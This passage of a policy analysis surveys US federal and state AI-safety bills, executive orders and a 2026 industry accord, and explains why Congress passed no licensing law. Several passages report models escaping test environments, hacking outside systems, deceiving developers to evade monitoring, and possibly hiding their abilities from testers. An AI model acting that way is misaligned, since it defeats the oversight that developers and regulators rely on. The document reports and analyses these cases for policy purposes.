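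Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a framework on catastrophic risks the same day a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the auditors

The most detailed bill came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft covered topics from AI literacy to international standards, but its rules for frontier models were the most important part for many developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft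 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill the same day.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, starts from the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations and includes the computing power used to refine a model after its first training run. A developer's duties depend on its size over the previous three years.

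- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's abilities, intended uses and risks by the time it releases the model, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also register, publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year.
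- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety work continuously.

A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model was. The Commerce Department could adjust the thresholds, but only upwards. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, the department could not lower the limit, although the bill requires it to consider such advances.

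The safety framework in the FRONTIER Act would make some of the voluntary promises of July 2023 enforceable. Each large developer would write down which abilities it considered dangerous, how it would test for them and how it would decide whether to release a model. The government would set minimum requirements, but much of the content would still come from the companies. Breaking the rules could bring penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas the 2023 promises carried none.

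The government would license the verification organizations, while developers could operate without a license. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The government may grant the license only if it finds every element of the plan adequate to ensure acceptable safety. If Amodei was right that reliable tests did not exist in 2023, and if they still don't, an official who applied this condition faithfully might have to reject every applicant.

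The bill would require a verification organization to lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This threat would give auditors a reason to be strict, much as the threat of Russell's recall was meant to influence developers. But developers choose and pay their auditors and may prefer lenient ones, which works against this incentive. The bill would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether the organizations remained independent.

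### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The organizations apply a very different standard from Russell's. Under theirs, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Russell considered certain behaviors unacceptable whatever the benefits.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion but has some chance *p* of causing a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is *p* × $1 trillion, so the benefits are larger as long as *p* is below 10 percent. An auditor who estimated *p* at 5 percent would have to accept the model, though no nuclear regulator would approve a reactor with those odds. The result also depends entirely on *p*, and two honest experts might differ by a factor of 100 when estimating it for a new kind of danger.

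The bill narrows its scope further by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in a specified way. It might give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Three of the behaviors Russell named (copying, hacking and help with weapons) therefore remain in some form, but they count only as causes of a large disaster. The definition does not cover defamation, which he also named.

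For smaller events the bill relies on reporting. A frontier developer must report stolen or altered parameters, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one has been hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. It also observes that the government would learn of many events but could act only on large ones. If a model copied itself to an outside server and did no damage there, the developer would have to report it within three days, but the government might have no power to require anything more.

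### Emergency orders

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verification organization that discovered such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

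The FRONTIER Act reaches further than Russell's recall in that it covers a model that a company has never sold and uses only in its own laboratory. It is much weaker in how long it can keep a model out of use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, so together they could last 135 days, after which the Secretary would need a fresh finding. Russell's plan keeps a system off the market until its developer proves that it is fit to return, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets a model return unless the Secretary can show that the danger persists, or earlier if the developer meets the conditions in the order.

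The Secretary also bears the burden of justifying the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer can then go to court. Russell's proposal lacked these protections. They help a wrongly accused company, but they also favor the developer whenever the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with AI.

The procedure would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have some bearing on the export order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but the government could argue that it issued the order for a different reason, to keep the model from foreign users. The new power might not have applied to Fable 5 either, because a few bypassed safeguards would hardly amount to an imminent catastrophe.

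*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills cleared by committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte and Trahan were still promoting theirs.

### Sanders and Casar ask for approval and a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a much stricter bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban would be permanent and the department would have Cabinet rank (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

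Developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. This is closer to the licensing that Bengio and Russell described than any other federal proposal since 2023. Developers would also bear most of the burden of proof, because they could not release a system without approval.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These characteristics resemble the red lines that scientists adopted in Beijing in 2024, but most of those red lines prohibited actions rather than capabilities.

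A ban on the capacity to deceive would, if taken literally, cover nearly every language model on the market, because any chatbot that can write fiction can also write a convincing lie. Many programming agents can edit the software that runs them. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the department would presumably have to read the ban more narrowly or set thresholds. Russell had avoided this problem by proposing rules about behavior.

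One argument for a ban on abilities is that an official who waits until a system has deceived its developers may act too late, and the most capable systems might behave well until they have a reason not to. But under such a ban, testers must prove what a system could do, and a system that can deceive people may be able to hide its abilities from them.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two men for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would therefore have the new department and the State Department seek agreements to ban superintelligence abroad. The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors presented it.

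### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress has acted on some narrower parts of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill against deceptive AI content in federal elections, which Klobuchar and Hawley had supported in 2023, had been reintroduced in both chambers but had not advanced further by August.

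None of the licensing or testing bills had become law by early December 2026, and those still pending will expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Lieu had already suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan AI committee if they won the House.

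| Proposal | Strongest federal power or penalty | What survives of Russell's ideas | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King's framework (April 2024) and bill (December 2024) | Framework: no release without a license. Bill: a new office to oversee frontier models | Prior permission and proof by the developer, for four dangers only | The bill expired in January 2025 |
| Thune–Klobuchar, S. 3312 (November 2023) | Companies certify their own highest-risk systems | A weak form of proof by the developer | Reached the Senate calendar in December 2024, then expired |
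| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 (September 2025) | No release without taking part in testing; at least $1 million a day | None in full; the Secretary of Energy must recommend licensing requirements | Awaiting a vote; sponsors asked for one in September 2026 |
| Blackburn's draft (2026) | The same testing program, plus lawsuits over defective AI products | None in full, though liability applies even to careful developers | Draft, not passed |
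| Warner, S. 5061 (July 2026) | Access for the NSA 21 days before release; at least $100,000 a day | None | Introduced, not passed |
| AI Safety Board bill (2026) | Early access 45 days before release | No approval requirement is known | Cruz blocked it in late September 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks (2026) | Power to block a release, with a role for the courts | Partial proof by the developer, on request | Stalled by 29 September 2026 |
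| Obernolte–Trahan FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Temporary suspension of a model; up to $10 million per violation per day | Forced withdrawal, but the government has to justify it | Introduced, not passed |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | No public release without final approval; a ban on superintelligence | Prior permission, most of the burden of proof, and a list of forbidden abilities | Presented on 23 September 2026, not passed |

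## Why Congress passed no licensing law

Congress failed to pass a licensing law in two different periods. From September 2023 to January 2025, Democrats controlled the Senate, Republicans controlled the House, and President Joe Biden was willing to regulate AI. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their framework into a bill during this period, and Romney's group introduced its bill two weeks before the period ended. Republicans then held both chambers and the White House, and Congress did not pass even the weaker bills, which would have required tests, reports or a kill switch instead of a license. People have blamed Senate procedure, the AI companies, President Trump, competition with China, and the weaknesses of licensing itself. Most of these explanations fit one period, or one kind of bill, better than the other.

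### Three plans in one Senate

Blumenthal and Hawley ran a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate usually sends bills about technology companies to the Commerce Committee, as it did with their testing bill in 2025. A licensing bill would probably have needed the Commerce Committee's help. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired that committee until January 2025, was backing a different bill, under which a federal AI safety institute would have written voluntary standards.

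Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had a third plan. On 13 September 2023, the day after the hearing on the framework, he held the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums", where Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others briefed senators. Schumer said afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. In May 2024 he and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap for AI policy. They wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense. They did not propose licensing, and came closest to it when they asked the committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before a model's release.

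Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame Schumer's closed meetings, which they had asked him to open in June 2023. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose guidelines Russell had drawn on for his shutdown duty. They argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. But Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned Altman, Russell and Smith in public, and its framework got no further than Schumer's roadmap. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

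Better evidence for the procedural explanation is that even very popular bills fail. At a September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal said he hoped AI rules could win a majority like the 91 to 3 Senate vote for the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). The House never voted on that bill.

Procedure does not block every bill, though. In early 2025 Cruz and Klobuchar got a law against nonconsensual sexual images, including deepfakes, through both chambers, with only two votes against it in the House. The same two senators joined Majority Leader Thune in the 2026 talks on advanced models, which stalled. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and could have brought his own bill to the floor, but the senators had not agreed on one. His deputy, John Barrasso, told reporters in mid-September that he did not see a solution ready for a vote, and Republican senators did not discuss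 AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Companies for and against

In May 2023, Altman asked senators for an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses. On 8 May 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership. He said he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules, and wanted a single, light federal framework.

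Other companies had been resisting regulation for some time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Blumenthal's subcommittee in September 2024 that AI companies often called any regulation premature because the science was too young. She said this amounted to admitting that they did not know how their systems worked or how to make them safe, while market pressure pushed them to move faster than their competitors. Blumenthal summed up the companies' message as "we're in favor of regulation, just not that regulation".

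Companies' responses to an actual bill are stronger evidence of their positions on regulation than what they told senators. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm and to be able to shut their models down. Russell and Bengio publicly supported it. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. After the legislature softened the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million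 to a group on the other side in February 2026.

Altman's public reversal came too late to explain why nobody wrote a licensing bill in 2023 or early 2024. Microsoft was still praising the framework then, and OpenAI had not yet come out against SB 1047. Company opposition also cannot fully explain why Congress passed no licensing law in 2026. Barrett reported that technology executives urged the United Nations to act that September, as lab employees voiced their fears in public. Amodei had become the industry's best-known advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced models.

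One reason is that many politicians did not trust the industry's request for regulation. Trump asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and presented this as a sign of a hoax. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were burning through their investors' money. Hawley reminded Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2024 that executives always seemed to have a financial interest in what they told it. A company's support does little to help a bill if lawmakers suspect its motives whichever side it takes.

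### Biden's order and Trump's opposition

Biden acted without Congress seven weeks after the framework appeared. His executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national security, to make companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its parameters, and what their safety tests had found. These reports were a form of registration. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring them quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

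The order made AI regulation more partisan. Republicans promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Because executive orders need no votes, they can take effect within weeks, and the next president can cancel them just as quickly.

Trump's opposition became blunter as the warnings grew. In September 2026, according to Solender, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. His administration had used such power in June to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. So Trump does not object to the government stopping a model. A licensing law would also let officials do that, but they would have to follow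 published criteria and defend their decisions in court. A president who already has export controls may see little to gain from such a law.

The main reason not to blame Trump is that the effort had already failed once before he returned to office. Some Republicans also openly disagreed with him. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", Hawley kept pressing for a vote, and Thune kept negotiating. But they also needed the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson sided with the president and could block a bill without Trump having to veto it.

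### The fight over preemption

By 2025 the debate over what Congress should require had become tied to whether federal law should override state law. That May the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into its budget bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Tillis opposed.

Senators' support for state AI laws was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz, who had led the effort to ban those laws, voted to remove the ban after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Still, enough Republicans had objected to the ban that it threatened the whole budget.

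Trump then tried an executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. Trump also used the order to request a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

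Preemption makes a federal safety law harder to pass because each side would have to give up something it already has. Suppose a bill requires developers to report serious incidents within three days and blocks state rules on AI development for three years. Companies would follow one set of rules instead of many, but a California Democrat would give up the state's current law and any stricter one it might pass in that time. The trade makes sense for that Democrat only if the federal rules are stronger than those the state has or is likely to get.

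The FRONTIER Act would block state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. The draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. Cantwell said she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and wanted the law to include independent testing. Democrats disagreed about whether to compromise. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group working with Republicans and another holding out for sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the bipartisan draft behind the FRONTIER Act.

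The dispute over whether to override state laws cannot explain Congress's first failure to pass a licensing law. No state had a law on the most advanced AI models before the end of 2024, so Congress had very little of that kind to override.

### "Our edge to China"

Speaker Johnson made the competition argument most simply in September 2026, when he warned that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China". He said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate". Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. When the White House presented its agreement with AI companies later that month, the vice president praised the choice to work with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

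Cruz put more weight on innovation. When he opened the 2025 hearing at which Altman testified, he described a choice between America's tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's command-and-control rules. That September he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. This is almost the reverse of licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to build AI systems.

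China restricts the release of AI services. Since August 2023 its rules have required companies to file public generative AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment, and in practice a company cannot launch such a service until the regulator accepts the filing. Chinese companies kept releasing competitive models under this system of prior approval. The tests concentrate on political content, so they aren't evidence that Beijing controls the dangers Russell and Amodei described.

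Johnson's warning is strongest against an open-ended pause like the one Sanders and Casar proposed a week later, and much weaker against the other bills. Warner's bill would give the government 21 days with a model before release, and a company could use those days for its own final tests. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Three months later, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), its leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. This recovery suggests that a delay of a few weeks would do little lasting harm, though one company's experience does not prove that the country's lead would survive a slow licensing agency. How much licensing would hurt competitiveness depends mostly on how long officials take to decide.

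### Doubts about the license itself

Some lawmakers and experts thought licensing was the wrong tool, for reasons that include unreliable tests, unclear thresholds and the advantage it gives to large companies. The doubts show in what supporters of regulation asked for next. At the hearing in September 2024, Toner proposed six measures that she called light-touch:

- transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems
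- research on measuring AI and making it safe
- a system of outside audits
- protection for whistleblowers
- more technical expertise in government
- clearer rules on who is liable for harm

None of them is a license. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions, wanted outside testing before and after release and an independent oversight body like the one in the framework. Blumenthal still said that day that the framework included a licensing regime. A year later, he and Hawley introduced a bill to create a testing program, leaving licensing to a future recommendation.

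Others doubted that Congress needed new rules, or needed them yet. Wimbish and Dayen asked why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. Tillis wanted the industry to start with its own "Manhattan Project" on self-regulation, after which Congress might codify some of the results. Existing law can address fraud, defective products and unfair competition, among other problems, but the government usually applies it after the harm is done.

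Doubts about licensing are the best explanation for why it faded from the main bills after 2024. They do not explain why Congress also failed to pass a testing program, a duty to report incidents, or a kill switch, since critics of licensing had recommended most of these as alternatives. Trump's opposition and the dispute over preemption are more convincing explanations for those failures. Public opposition is not a plausible cause. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The poll gives Congress a reason to act but not to choose any particular bill, since a voter who wants guardrails may have no opinion on whether they should include a license.

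### Promises and state laws instead

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Johnson said that he and the president were summoning AI leaders to the White House, Trump signed an agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and release the most advanced models:

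1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

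The companies also accepted that their models should not hack into or enter other systems in unintended ways, a rule similar to one of Russell's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed cases in which models got out of test environments.

This is more specific than the promises of July 2023, which left open who should check a company's work. But the auditors report to the company's board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, the second layer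 would have helped only if managers had heeded it.

A voluntary promise has limited legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and it has punished companies for breaking public promises about privacy. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety controls. Either kind of case requires a false or misleading statement, so a company that made vague promises and kept them badly would probably avoid liability.

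States have gone further than Congress, though they have not required licenses either. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047.

| Measure | What it asks for | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Security testing before release and sharing of risk information | Nobody directly | None |
| Biden's order (October 2023 to January 2025) | Reports on very large training runs and safety tests | The federal government | Small fines or prison under the Defense Production Act |
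| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety framework; report of a critical incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027) | Published safety framework; report of an incident within 72 hours | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
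| Trump's order (June 2026) | Invitation to share models before release | Nobody | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight | Nobody directly | None |

Neither state law gives officials the power to approve a model before release. A California prosecutor can fine a large developer for failing to publish a safety framework, failing to follow it, or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine for one violation is less than an hour's revenue for a product that earns $10 billion a year. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, if the deception shows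 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

These state laws may still have reduced the pressure for a federal one. Large companies sell the same models in every state, so a framework published for California is useful everywhere. But the laws also gave companies a reason to want a federal law that would replace them.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. In an NBC exit poll cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, and opposition to data centers was especially strong. Voters chose to restrict them in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. A new member of Congress could reasonably read those results as a mandate to address electricity bills before dangerous models.

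The Democratic majority will be larger than the one Blumenthal had in 2023 but still too small to pass a law on its own. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado expected Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). They would then need four Republicans to end a debate and eleven to override a veto, which takes 67 votes if every senator is present. In the House, an override takes 290 votes. Trump will be president until January 2029, so a bill he opposes would need many Republicans to break with him publicly.

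Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, that the Senate was acting too slowly. He asked for outside evaluation of models, rules to hold companies accountable, and a select committee on AI, and he wanted the Senate to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves autonomously. He did not mention licensing. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and a joint congressional committee.

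Democrats can investigate without Republican votes or the president's signature. They gain the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, and several have already announced inquiries, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised one into Nvidia and into what he called a corrupt abuse of power by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department. The FRONTIER Act would put Commerce in charge of frontier models. Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, prefers Commerce to the security agencies because the public could see its work, but her colleagues may hesitate to give new powers to an official they are investigating.

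The accord might become a starting point for a bill, because its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump would find it harder to call such a bill a hoax after signing the accord. The bill would require companies to hire outside auditors and report to their boards, but companies would still decide whether to release a model.
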